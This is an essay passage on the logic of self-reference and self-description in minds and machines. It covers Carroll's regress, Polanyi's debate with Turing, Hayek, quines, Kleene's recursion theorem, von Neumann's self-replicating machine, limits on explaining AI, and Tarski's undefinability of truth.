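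Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, describes the same thing in a mind. In *Created Already In Motion*, he says that the Tortoise lacks a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever it already believes X and "if X then Y". He adds that a rock lacks this process too, and that no program, however persuasive, can run on a rock. The philosopher Peter Winch applied the Tortoise's lesson to people. In a passage quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, he says that learning to infer is "learning to do something", and he thought that no set of explicit instructions could sum up a human activity.

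This explains why working machines don't get stuck as Achilles did. The sum-checker compares the digits and prints TRUE when they match, without consulting a sentence that states this rule.

A machine can follow a bad rule as easily as a good one. A program might write down X whenever it had Y and "if X then Y". Given "if it has rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", it would conclude that it had rained, even if the street was wet only because someone had just washed a car. To decide which rule to trust, someone has to reason about both, and that reasoning also requires rules.

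### Endless chains, circles and stopping points

The ancient Greek sceptics raised a general form of this problem. When someone gives a reason for a belief, we can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on. Either the chain goes on for ever, or it comes back to something already in it, or it stops at something that has no reason behind it. The sceptics thought that none of these could justify a belief, but other philosophers have since defended each of them.

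The American philosopher Peter Klein defended endless chains of reasons. He held that a person must have a further reason available whenever one is called for, but needn't have gone through them all, just as people can count without having counted every number. The poster who imagined an endless tower of co-brains took a similar view. But a chain's length alone doesn't provide support. If each machine in an endless row of sum-checkers certifies the one before it, and they all have the same misprint, every certificate is worthless and going further along the row won't reveal the error.

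The argument for ending a chain of justification without a further reason is that some beliefs are more certain than any argument for them. For example, it is hard to think of a premise more certain than "1 = 1" that could be used to prove it. An engineer who checks the 200 table entries will also stop somewhere, perhaps at counting marbles. The usual objection is that if one person may stop without a reason, anyone may stop at any belief.

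Yudkowsky begins *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) by asking why he believes the sun will rise tomorrow. He believes it because the sun has risen on thousands of other days, but why should the future be like the past? Appealing to the laws of physics doesn't settle this, since one can ask why they should hold tomorrow. He could appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest theory that fits the facts, and say that it has worked on past problems, but that is another appeal to the past. An imagined critic then complains that science, too, depends on unjustified assumptions.

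Yudkowsky recommends continuing to ask questions, including about one's own reasoning, and using that same reasoning to answer them. Nobody can examine their mind from outside it, so the only alternative is to leave it unexamined. He admits that this makes the justification circular, but he tells readers not to treat the circularity as a reason to stop, and to criticise their own methods of criticism as fully as they can. He thinks this is different from trusting a scrap of paper merely because "Trust me" is written on it.

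The sum-checker shows how much a machine can learn this way. Its table has separate entries for 7 + 5 and 5 + 7. If only the entry for 7 + 5 has the misprint, the program can add the numbers in both orders, get 13 and 12, and detect an error without outside help. It can then add 4 to 7, add 1 to the result, and get 12 again, which is some evidence that the entry for 7 + 5 is the wrong one. These checks are much better than repeating the original calculation, which would give 13 again.

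The fault in the machine with the stuck carry cell is harder to detect. The machine gets 2 for 7 + 5, 5 + 7, and 7 + 4 + 1. These answers agree because arithmetic without carrying is consistent.

The philosopher Susan Haack found the same problem with rules of inference in 1976. One can defend modus ponens by pointing out that "if X then Y" is false when X is true and Y is false, so if X and "if X then Y" are both true, Y must be true. Applying this defence to a particular case requires modus ponens. Haack then gave a matching defence of the bad rule that infers X from Y and "if X then Y". Suppose Y and "if X then Y" are both true, and let Q be the statement "if 'if X then Y' is true, then Y is true". Q is true because both its parts are true. The meaning of "if" also ensures that if X is true, Q is true. From these two facts, the bad rule infers that X is true, which is what its defender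 wanted to prove.

Yudkowsky acknowledges cases like this. He imagines beings who expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. When asked why they keep using a method that has never worked, they cite its past failures as a reason to expect it to work next time. He is right that examining one's own reasoning is better than not examining it, and doing so can reveal real mistakes. But a reasoner who finds none may be either correct or consistently wrong.

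### Polanyi and the person behind the machine

Polanyi chose to end the series of judgements with a person. In September 1949 he wrote a short statement for a discussion at the University of Manchester on whether a machine can represent the mind. Blum (2010) published it with the minutes in *Michael Polanyi*. Polanyi assumed that a computing machine can do exactly what a formal logical procedure can, which is to handle symbols by exact rules and announce results. He then argued that minds can do more.

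Polanyi took his opening examples from Gödel and the logician Alfred Tarski. He thought they had shown that a mind can always reflect on a formal system and add new truths to it, by a procedure that nobody could formalise. Someone wrote in the margin, "But we can formalize the meta-language." (A *metalanguage* is the language used to talk about the sentences of another language.) Blum thinks the handwriting could be Turing's.

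Polanyi also took an example from law. Reformers in France and Switzerland repeatedly tried to bind judges to a strict application of the legal code, and each time a body of interpretation grew up around the code. Polanyi quoted Kant's explanation that to decide by rule whether a case falls under a rule, you need a second rule, and then you have to judge whether that one applies. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but nobody can teach. Polanyi added that if nobody can teach it, nobody can build it into a machine. Kant's argument closely resembles Carroll's regress, but concerns applying rules rather than accepting premises.

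Polanyi developed the argument further in "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics", a three-page article, and again in his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Mullins (2023) explains in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture “Rules of Rightness”* that Polanyi reused the ideas of the Manchester statement in the article. The steps of the argument are clearest in "Rules of Rightness", a lecture he gave in Chicago in 1954. A researcher later found the typescript, and the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* printed it in 2023.

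According to the lecture, a mark on paper is a symbol in a formal system only if someone can recognise it wherever it appears and knows how to use it. A string of symbols is an axiom only if someone takes it to mean something, and a series of operations on symbols is a proof only if it convinces someone that whatever satisfies the axioms will also satisfy the theorem. The person can be mistaken each time. Polanyi called this recognising, understanding and accepting the *semantic functions* of the system, and the system's own rules do not perform them.

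Polanyi agreed that people can formalise some informal judgements. An engineer could write a program that recognises handwritten sevens, for instance, but someone would still have to understand the program and rely on it. He thought it sensible to reduce the informal part but absurd to try to remove it. He compared the attempt to a Hungarian transport minister's order to detach the last carriage from every train in order to stop last carriages from swaying.

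Polanyi drew a conclusion about brains as well as computers. A psychologist who discovered a mechanism that fully accounted for how another person solves a certain kind of problem could use that person as a calculator. The psychologist would understand the answers and judge whether to rely on them, but the mechanism in the psychologist's notes would include neither the understanding nor the judgement. Polanyi saw nothing wrong with describing a person this way when a doctor records a reflex or an epileptic seizure. He thought it inconsistent between equals, because the observer denies the other person powers that the observer is using at that moment. In "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics", he concluded that a machine can represent the mind that someone is studying, but not the mind that does the studying.

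Polanyi is right that a formal system on paper does nothing until someone uses it. The same is true of a printed listing of the sum-checker, but the running program distinguishes a 7 from a 5 without containing any sentence that says it has done so correctly. Polanyi would answer that this counts as recognising a 7 only because a person uses the machine for arithmetic. Kripke raised a similar doubt about both machines and people. Polanyi exempts people on the grounds that a person can do sums without a machine, while a machine can't function as a calculator without a person. This shows that people don't need calculators, but it leaves open whether something mechanical does the recognising when people add.

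Polanyi's contrast between observed and observing minds has a similar weakness. A second psychologist could study the first, who would then be an observed mind. Likewise, when a program holds a model of another program, that model doesn't include how the first program interprets it. There is a real difference between the roles of assessor and assessed, but Polanyi treated it as a difference between minds and machines.

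### The replies at Manchester

The philosopher Dorothy Emmet organised the discussion, held on 27 October 1949. The speakers included Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the zoologist J. Z. Young. An unnamed member of the philosophy department took notes, which Jack Copeland later edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Hodges describes the meeting as a stimulus for Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*.

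Polanyi had said that a mind can keep finding true sentences that a given formal system leaves undecided, and that no machine can carry out this procedure. Newman, the first to reply, answered that Gödel's method for finding such sentences follows a definite rule, so a machine can apply it. He didn't think logic could settle the question of minds and machines. In his view, the question rested on a belief that a machine can do nothing radically new, which people should investigate by experiment. He thought the interesting test was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

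Newman was right that a program can find the sentences by constructing one, adding it to the axioms and starting again. But Polanyi had also said that the mind sees that they are true, and following the rule doesn't show this. The rule also works on an inconsistent system, where the sentence it produces is false. The sentence in effect states that the system can't prove it, and an inconsistent system proves everything. Anyone using the rule therefore needs some reason to trust the system they start from. According to the minutes, Polanyi answered by stressing the semantic function, which he held could not be formalised.

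Later, Turing said that a machine that arrives at a contradiction can go back and look at what led to it. Jefferson thought this counted against machines and asked whether human beings do this. Turing answered that mathematicians do.

Turing then said that a person can do an addition on a blackboard either by consciously working towards the answer or by habit, while the nerves run a mechanism of their own that the person knows nothing about. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that someone could eventually specify the semantic function, and objected that a machine is fully specifiable while a mind is not. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to find the program inside even quite a simple machine, and people who study the brain are in the same position, but it doesn't follow that there is no program to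 find.

Wolfe Mays, who was in the room, complained many years later that Turing had confused the mind with the brain, since Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable. Polanyi himself answered that experience cannot decide a logical question. He said that any specification of the mind implies the presence of something unspecified. This seems right about specifications, because someone always has to understand the terms. But that is also true of a specification of the sum-checker, and Polanyi accepted that machines of that kind are fully specifiable, so he can't use the argument against the mind alone. Turing's reply therefore stands, though it shows only that the mind may be specifiable.

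### Acting without a written licence

Polanyi's followers still defend the idea that all performance relies on things the performer hasn't examined. Héder's examples in *Knowing your robot* (2026) include swimmers, most of whom keep extra air in their lungs without noticing it. Someone who tried to examine every part of a skill while using it would lose the skill. Héder accepts that robots can ride bicycles, but treats it as an open question whether they have such *tacit knowledge*. In *The Emergence of Mind* (2015), Bocharova reconsiders Polanyi's rejection of neural models in light of connectionism, the study of networks that learn from examples. Such networks weaken the link Polanyi made between being a machine and following rules that someone has written out.

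A machine can therefore still reason despite the regress, because it can act on a rule without first stating that it accepts the rule. But the regress does limit what any statement of its reasons can include. Achilles might have tried to end the regress with the general premise that whenever true premises guarantee a conclusion, one should accept the conclusion. This covers every step, including steps that use the premise itself. But the Tortoise could agree to it and still ask why it should accept Z, because applying the general premise to this particular triangle takes another inference.

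A finite statement can describe, in general terms, everything a reasoner accepts, but it can't contain every acceptance it relies on, because the reasoner still has to use the statement. An engineer can point to the line of code that makes a program act on its own explanation. If the program also prints "I accept this explanation", it adds another sentence that any reader, including the program itself, still has to use.

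## Whether a machine can contain a complete description of itself

A machine that can't list everything it accepts might still contain a complete description of itself, because the description only has to cover how the machine works. The enlarged sum-checker contained a description of the original program but not of the parts its makers had added. Describing those parts would seem to require adding more, which would also need describing.

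The American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated this problem with a well-known example in 1899. Suppose someone draws a perfect map of England on a patch of ground in England. The map shows everything in the country, so it must include a small map of itself, and that small map must include a smaller one. At a scale of 1 to 1,000, a country 600 kilometres long needs a map 600 metres long. The map of the map is 60 centimetres long, the next is 0.6 millimetres, and two steps later the map is only a few atoms across. A real map has to stop there, so it is incomplete.

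A program also cannot contain a copy of its whole text plus even one other character, because it would then be longer than itself.

### Hayek's argument from complexity

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), reached a similar conclusion about brains by a different argument. In his theory, the brain sorts nerve impulses into classes, and an impulse counts as a sensation of a certain kind because of the further impulses it sets off. Explaining something means building a model of it in the brain, and Hayek treated this modelling as sorting many things at once. Any limit on what a sorting apparatus can sort therefore limits what a brain can explain.

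Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and an apparatus's complexity by the number of kinds of object it can respond to differently. If objects can have or lack each of ten properties, an object belongs to at most ten classes, but the apparatus needs a different response to each of the 1,024 possible combinations. The apparatus is therefore always more complex than the objects it sorts. Hayek concluded that no apparatus can fully explain anything as complex as itself, and that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

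One of his illustrations is a calculating machine whose highest number is 999,999,999. There are 500 million ways of adding two different numbers to get that total, 499,999,999 ways of getting 999,999,998, and so on. The machine can therefore do far more calculations than it can count on its display.

Hayek thought we could still have what he called an *explanation of the principle*. Most people know roughly how a clock works, though they couldn't build one or say where its hands will be at a given moment. Physicists may fully understand how waves form and still be unable to predict the shape of a particular wave. An explanation of the detail would allow such predictions, though Hayek thought the two kinds of explanation differed only in degree. He ruled out a detailed explanation of even a single thought, because in his theory a thought is defined by its relation to everything else in the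 mind.

Hayek had a practical reason for making the argument. The economist Paul Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, traces it to a 1943 essay against psychologists and philosophers who wanted to replace all talk of beliefs and purposes with physical descriptions. If the brain can't complete the physical description, people who study human action have to go on talking about beliefs. But Hayek allowed that a more complex brain might explain ours, though not itself, and that people might even build a machine that could predict what a brain will do.

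Hayek's argument is weak where it moves from sorting to self-description. Hayek does show that an apparatus can't have a separate response to every possible apparatus of its own kind. One that answers yes or no to 1,024 kinds of object could have been wired in 2 to the power 1,024 ways, far more than it can tell apart. But to describe itself, it only has to describe the one wiring it has. A few pages of the calculating machine's manual describe how it does all its calculations, even though the machine can't display how many there are.

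Hayek would be right that a machine can't contain a complete, separate record of its present state. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has no room for another 1,000 bits recording what those bits contain. But a program's text can stay the same while the program runs, and a machine can hold all of that text without storing a second copy of everything in its memory.

### A program that prints itself

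In the programming language Python, the command `print("hello")` prints the word hello. A program of this form always prints nine fewer characters than it contains, because it doesn't print the word `print`, the brackets or the quotation marks. Putting the missing characters inside the quotation marks makes the program longer too, so the output is still shorter than the program.

The way out is to store a text once and use it twice. We first write a line that prints the stored text, which we call `s`, once with quotation marks and once without. Then we choose that same line as the text to store:

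```
s = 'print("s =", repr(s)); print(s)'
print("s =", repr(s)); print(s)
```

The first line stores everything between the single quotation marks. In the second line, `repr(s)` means the stored text with its quotation marks, so the first command prints "s =" followed by the quoted text, which reproduces the first line of the program. The second command prints the stored text without quotation marks, which reproduces the second line, so the output matches the program character for character.

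Programmers call this a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program contains enough to make a copy of itself but doesn't contain the copy, since the stored text has 31 characters and the two lines together have 68.

A program can also keep its own text in memory instead of printing it. *Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality* (Szangolies, 2021) gives an example program that rebuilds its own text, reports the length, and searches the text for a question mark. If it finds one, it produces a copy of itself. Otherwise it prints a message saying it will not.

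The logician Stephen Kleene had proved in 1938 that the same trick works for any task a program can do. His *recursion theorem* concerns programs that take two inputs, a program's text p and something else, x. For every such program t, there is a program e that takes only x and does with it exactly what t would do with e and x:

e(x) = t(e, x) for every x.

If t never finishes on some input, neither does e. The proof is short:

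1. For any program p, let D(p) be the program that takes x and runs p on the pair (p, x). Writing D(p) only takes some editing of p's text.
2. Let q be the program that takes a pair (p, x), works out D(p), and runs t on (D(p), x).
3. Let e be D(q). Given x, the program e runs q on (q, x), and q then runs t on (D(q), x), which is (e, x).

Giving q its own text as an input does the same job as using the stored line twice.

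Suppose t does everything the sum-checker does and can also answer questions about any program text it receives. Then, by the theorem, there is a sum-checker that can answer questions about its own complete text, including the parts that do the answering. The mathematician Samuel Alexander has used the theorem to construct idealised machines that know their own programs.

### One description, used in two ways

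The mathematician John von Neumann faced the same problem in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build another machine like itself. According to the old doctrine of *preformation*, a living thing starts as a tiny, fully formed copy inside its parent. If that copy can reproduce, it must contain a still smaller copy, as Royce's map does.

Von Neumann replaced the copy with a description, such as a long tape of instructions. As Szangolies sets it out, the machine has three working parts. A *constructor* reads the description of any machine and builds that machine. A *duplicator* copies any description without following it. A *supervisor* sets the constructor going, then the duplicator, and puts the new description into the new machine. If N stands for the three parts together and T(N) for a description of them, then

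N + T(N) builds another N + T(N).

The description covers the constructor, the duplicator and the supervisor, but not itself. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the duplicator copies it for the new machine. The machine uses one tape both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, much as living cells use their DNA to make proteins and also copy it.

If someone adds a part to the description, the next machine will have the new part and will pass it on. Mistakes are also passed on, so if the description includes a sum-checker with a misprinted table, the machine's descendants will have the same misprint.

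Szangolies points out that a quine differs from von Neumann's machine, which does its own building and whose description includes the part that builds. The two lines of Python above do nothing until a computer runs them, and they don't describe the computer. A full description of a running program has to include the rules the computer follows to carry out instructions. These rules are finite too, so a programmer can add them to the stored text.

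### Pictures that need a viewer

Szangolies uses von Neumann's machine to answer an old objection to the idea that minds work by representing the world. John Locke compared the mind to a dark room with a small hole, through which light casts a picture on the wall. But somebody has to look at the picture. If the viewer understands it by forming another picture inside, that second picture needs a viewer too. If the picture is instead its own viewer, it has to represent everything about itself, including the fact that it represents itself, the fact that it represents that fact, and so on.

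Szangolies proposes that a pattern of activity in the brain could work like von Neumann's machine, continually rebuilding itself from its own description. The senses would add information about the surroundings to the description, and the next version of the pattern would include it. The pattern could also calculate from its description that reaching for the apple on the table would provide food. The pattern would need neither a separate viewer nor an endless series of smaller pictures.

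This removes the problem of size, but it is less clear that it removes the problem of meaning. Szangolies warns that a program doesn't gain self-knowledge merely by having access to its own code. In another of his examples, a box has four switches and three lamps, and a table of 16 lines describes everything it does. With the switches up, down, down and up, the lamps are off, on and on. If "up" and "on" stand for 1, the switches give the binary numbers 2 and 1, the lamps give 3, and the box is adding. If "up" and "on" stand for 0, the same switches give 1 and 2 and the lamps give 4. If "up" and "on" stand for 1 but we read the digits from right to left, the switches again give 1 and 2 but the lamps give 6. These are three different functions, and storing the whole table inside the box would not determine which one it computes.

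Szangolies thinks conscious experience settles such questions, because it gives the pattern access to its own intrinsic nature as well as its structure. That is a large assumption, and nothing in von Neumann's construction supports it. Szangolies also finds that a regress returns when one version of the pattern has to decide whether to trust the next version's reasoning, though this is a problem of certification.

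### A machine that contradicts predictions

Hayek said that the brain could never predict in detail the results of its own operations. The recursion theorem doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a program holds its own text and runs that text to predict what it will print. The simulated program soon starts a simulation of its own, which starts another, so the original program never produces a prediction. This regress resembles the one in Royce's maps, except that each level adds running time instead of getting smaller.

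A machine can also falsify any prediction it is given of its next output. A *contrary machine* takes a prediction, either TRUE or FALSE, and prints the other one. A two-line table describes it completely. An observer who sees which prediction the machine has received can work out what it will print, as long as the observer doesn't then give the machine this new prediction in place of the old one.

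Keeping a prediction secret from a program doesn't always prevent the program from contradicting it, because the program may be able to compute the prediction itself. For any program P meant to predict from another program's text whether it will print TRUE or FALSE, the recursion theorem shows that there is a program that runs P on its own text and prints the opposite of whatever P predicts. P is therefore either wrong about this program or never gives an answer. Since P has the program's complete text, a complete description doesn't guarantee that a given predictor can derive every output from it.

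### Explanations that confirm themselves

Predictions can also help make themselves true. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, study cases where the explanation people accept affects what happens, such as a social network that has to persuade its first users that most of their friends have already joined. They treat an explanation as a program that makes predictions, and prove that there is always one whose predictions match what happens once it has had its effect. The proof uses the same kind of self-application as Kleene's.

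When the explanations are ordinary programs, this result is compatible with the fact that no prediction can match the contrary machine. A program may run for ever and so never make a prediction. Suppose the contrary machine runs whatever explanation it receives and reverses the result. The matching explanation is then a program that runs itself in order to reverse its own answer. It never gets an answer to reverse, so it makes no prediction, and it matches the machine only because neither produces an output.

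A self-confirming explanation that makes a prediction needn't be correct about anything beyond that prediction. A machine might print whatever the accepted explanation predicts it will print. An explanation that predicts TRUE for "7 + 5 = 13" would then confirm itself, and so would one that predicts FALSE, but only the second would make the machine give the right verdict on the sum. An explanation can also be wrong about causes. A rumour that a bank will fail because its manager has stolen the deposits may start a run that ruins the bank, even if the manager is honest.

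Pavlovic and Pavlovic also construct explanations that observation can test but never refute. As a process moves from one state to the next, the explanation changes in a way it had already predicted. They suggest that learning machines may drift into false beliefs of this kind, but have tried their constructions only on toy examples. The theorem is less alarming, because its explanation is built from the process and gets every output right. Any false part of the explanation must concern states that nobody can observe.

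### How long a faithful explanation must be

A description can be complete and fit inside the machine, yet be far too long for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality that relates the length of an explanation to how well a system performs and how complicated its task is. It uses these quantities:

- The *environment* is a range of questions X with right answers Y, some more likely to come up than others. E stands for the average over these questions and answers.
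- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the system gives the right answer. The *perplexity* is 1 divided by this probability, and its logarithm, −log Q(Y|X), measures how badly the system does. With logarithms to base 2, a right answer with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits.
- A *completely faithful explanation* for question X, written e(X), is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible answer as precisely as anyone likes. |e(X)| is its length in characters and L is the largest number of bits a character takes, which is 7 for plain English text.
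- The *conditional Kolmogorov complexity* C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer Y when given X. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list of results.

The inequality is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e(X)| + 2 log(L|e(X)| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c,

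where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the question or the answer. The idea behind the proof is that a faithful explanation provides the probability of every answer. One can then design a code in which likely answers have short codewords, so that an answer with probability Q takes about −log Q bits. The explanation and the codeword together make a program that produces the answer, and it can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The extra logarithm pays for marking where the explanation ends.

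A telephone directory shows the trade-off. Suppose a directory lists a million people, each with a seven-digit number chosen at random, and the system is always asked to list all the numbers in order. A random seven-digit number takes about 23.3 bits, so the complexity of the full answer is about 23.3 million bits. The table leaves out the constant and the logarithm, which is at most about 50 bits.

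| System | Log perplexity, in millions of bits | Shortest possible faithful explanation, in millions of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every number correctly | 0 | 23.3 |
| Gives the first three digits and guesses the other four | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Guesses every digit | 23.3 | close to 0 |

A faithful explanation of the perfect system needs about 3.3 million characters at 7 bits each, while one sentence is enough to explain the system that guesses everything.

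This trade-off exists because the directory is fixed. If the system had to predict a million new coin tosses, it could do no better than give every sequence the same probability. Its log perplexity would be a million bits, already about as large as the complexity of the results, and one sentence would explain the system. Suzuki and Wang note that unpredictability alone therefore doesn't require a long explanation. The inequality matters when the question determines the answer but no short rule produces it. They suspect that human language is like this, since nobody wrote a short program that produced good text before large language models arrived. But they admit that nobody can calculate the complexity of such an environment in practice.

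Under these definitions, the inequality also can't require the explanation of a single answer to be much longer than the answer. Any answer can be written directly into a program that prints it, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. A verdict of TRUE or FALSE takes one bit, so the inequality sets no useful minimum length for explaining a single verdict. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "for this statement the system prints TRUE with probability 0.93" would be completely faithful if the number were exact, though it doesn't explain how the system reached its verdict. They point out that one can count the machine's internal numbers as part of its output. The output then becomes much longer, and the inequality may matter again.

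### Short and intelligible

Suzuki and Wang argue that an explanation must at least be short to be intelligible to people, though they don't fully define intelligibility. They calculate that someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits of English a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read. One objection is that a long text can be easy to follow if it is regular. They reply that a regular text has a short equivalent, such as the one-line program that prints "01" a million times.

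An explanation can be intelligible even if nobody could read it from beginning to end, provided that people can find their way around it and understand each part. A telephone directory, for example, is irregular and millions of characters long, but nobody finds it hard to understand. People learn that it lists names in alphabetical order with a number beside each, and then look up the one they want. Hayek would have called the description of how the directory is arranged an explanation of the principle.

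A shorter explanation can also be harder to use. Turing's column totals made a sum easier to check by adding to what was on the page. The shortest program for a task may leave out every intermediate result and take an enormous time to run. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, a limit that Suzuki and Wang acknowledge in their work. They also consider only completely faithful explanations, so the theorem doesn't show how much shorter an explanation could be if it were allowed even tiny errors.

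A language model has too many weights for a person to read, and nobody knows how to work out most of what they do. But a computer can copy the 56 billion bits in seconds, so a machine can hold and use a complete description of itself that no person could read. The few sentences a language model writes to explain an answer leave out almost all of that description.

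## Whether a language can define truth for its own sentences

A program that holds its own complete text can describe how it reaches each verdict. To certify its verdicts, it must also be able to state that they are true. For a single verdict, the word "true" adds nothing, because the program can print "7 + 5 = 12" instead of "the sentence '7 + 5 = 12' is true". But "every sentence this program accepts is true" covers infinitely many sentences, and nobody can write them all out.

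Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, set out what a word has to do to mean "true". Every sentence of the language has an equivalence like this one:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side of each equivalence contains the name of a sentence, and the right side is the sentence itself. Tarski called each equivalence a partial definition of truth, because it explains what the truth of that one sentence consists in. A definition of truth is adequate if all the equivalences follow from it. The same sentences are true under any two adequate definitions, because both definitions must match the right side of each equivalence. Logicians call an expression that satisfies all the equivalences a *truth predicate*.

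### A definition for a small language

If a language has only finitely many sentences, a list of the true ones will do. Tarski gave a definition of this kind in 1933, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions*. A language with infinitely many sentences needs rules. For a language of sums with the words "not" and "and", three rules are enough:

- "a + b = c" is true if and only if the numbers that a and b name add up to the number that c names.
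- "Not S" is true if and only if S is not true.
- "S and R" is true if and only if S is true and R is true.

These rules make "7 + 5 = 12 and not 7 + 5 = 13" true, because the first sum is correct and the second isn't.

The phrase "for every x" causes a difficulty. The sentence "for every x, x + 0 = x" is true, but its part "x + 0 = x" is neither true nor false until we choose a number for x. Tarski therefore started with *satisfaction*, a relation between formulas and choices of numbers for their variables. Choosing 4 for x satisfies "x + 0 = x". A choice satisfies "for every x, F" if F is still satisfied when we replace the number chosen for x with any other. A sentence is true if every choice satisfies it.

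Arithmetic, the language of whole numbers with addition, multiplication, "not", "and" and "for every", can state part of this definition itself. ("There is an x" is short for "not for every x not".) Sentences have code numbers, so formulas of arithmetic can refer to them. Formulas can also describe any mechanical calculation, including the one given by the three rules above. A sentence "for every x, F(x)" is true if F(n) is true for every number n, so defining its truth requires another "for every". A sentence with two of these phrases requires two in the definition, and so on. Arithmetic can define truth in this way for all sentences with at most ten of these phrases, or at most a thousand, but each definition only covers sentences up to a fixed number of them.

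Tarski removed the limit by using infinite sets. In his definition, a choice of values for the variables satisfies a formula if some relation obeys all the rules for satisfaction and pairs that choice with that formula. The relation contains infinitely many pairs, and the variables of arithmetic stand only for numbers, so this definition can't be written in arithmetic. That alone doesn't rule out a different formula of arithmetic that defines satisfaction.

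### A sentence that describes itself

No formula can, and the proof uses the trick behind the quine, the Python program that prints itself. Quine himself found an English version, which Serény, in *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*, discusses. To build it, write the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" twice, first inside quotation marks and then without them. The result is a sentence about the quoted phrase. It states that anyone who puts the phrase after a quotation of itself will get a false sentence. But doing this gives the same sentence again, so the sentence in effect states that it is false. Serény points out that this relies on English word order and would be ungrammatical in Hungarian. Arithmetic uses substitution instead. Heck, in *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic*, gives the standard construction, in which ⌜A⌝ stands for the code number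 of A:

1. The *diagonalisation* of a formula A(x) is the sentence "there is an x such that x = ⌜A(x)⌝ and A(x)". It states that A(x) holds of its own code number.
2. A program can calculate the code of the diagonalisation from the code of the formula. Arithmetic therefore has a formula D(x, y) that means "y is the code of the diagonalisation of the formula with code x".
3. Let B be any property that arithmetic can express, and let F(x) be "there is a y such that D(x, y) and B(y)". F(x) means that the diagonalisation of the formula with code x has the property B.
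4. Let G be the diagonalisation of F(x). Then G states that the diagonalisation of F(x) has the property B. But the diagonalisation of F(x) is G.

The *diagonal lemma* is the theorem that for every formula B(x) there is a sentence G such that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove that G holds if and only if B(⌜G⌝) holds, where ⌜G⌝ is the code of G. If B(x) is "x is even", then G in effect states that its own code is even, and we can check whether it is by working out the code. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, concluded that self-referring sentences are as legitimate as arithmetic.

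G refers to itself with a description, not a name, and Heck found that this sometimes matters. The English sentence "the right-hand side of this sentence is true if and only if its left-hand side is false" is paradoxical. The standard construction turns it into a sentence that begins with "there is" and so has no left-hand or right-hand side. Both halves of the claim are then false, so the "if and only if" is true and the sentence is a harmless theorem. Heck recovers the paradox with a stronger version of the lemma that keeps the sentence's structure.

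### Tarski's theorem

Suppose that arithmetic has a formula True(x) that is an adequate definition of truth for arithmetic. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "not True(x)" gives a sentence λ for which

λ if and only if not True(⌜λ⌝).

Since the definition is adequate, we also have

λ if and only if True(⌜λ⌝).

Together these imply that True(⌜λ⌝) holds if and only if it doesn't, which is a contradiction. So arithmetic has no such formula. This is *Tarski's theorem*, and λ is a version of the ancient *liar sentence*, "This sentence is not true".

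We can't avoid the problem by adding "true" to arithmetic as a new, undefined word and taking all the equivalences as axioms. The version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) covers this case, since it states that any theory that extends arithmetic and contains all the equivalences for its own sentences is inconsistent.

For any formula proposed as a definition of truth, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that the formula misclassifies. If the formula means "x is provable" in some sound system, that sentence is true but the system can't prove it.

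The theorem also implies that no program can print TRUE for every true sentence of arithmetic and FALSE for every false one. Arithmetic can express the formula "the program prints TRUE for x", so such a program would let arithmetic define its own truth, which the theorem rules out.

### A second language to judge the first

Tarski argued that the liar paradox depends on two assumptions. One is that the language is *semantically closed*, which means that it can name its own sentences, apply "true" to them, and assert all the equivalences, such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The other is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. Tarski was unwilling to change logic, so he gave up semantically closed languages, which he thought science could do without. He also thought that asking whether everyday language is consistent has no precise meaning, because nobody has specified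 exactly which expressions are its sentences.

Tarski's remedy uses two languages. The *object language* is the one whose sentences we are judging, and the *metalanguage* is the one in which we define truth for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* gives an example with German as the object language and English as the metalanguage. The metalanguage needs a name and a translation for every sentence of the object language, and it must also be what Tarski called "essentially richer". For example, a language in which we can talk about sets of numbers is richer in this way than arithmetic. If the metalanguage were no richer, we could translate it into the object language and rebuild the liar paradox there.

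The liar sentence then causes no contradiction. Arithmetic is level 0, and level 1 adds the word "true₀", which applies only to true sentences of level 0. The diagonal lemma still gives a sentence that in effect states "I am not true₀". But this sentence contains "true₀", so it belongs to level 1. "True₀" therefore doesn't apply to it, and what it states is correct. To call it true, we need the word "true₁" at level 2.

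In a hierarchy of languages, no level can define truth for itself. Mathematicians generally treat set theory as the standard for correct proof, yet set theory can't define truth for its own sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual solution is to give the definition informally in English.

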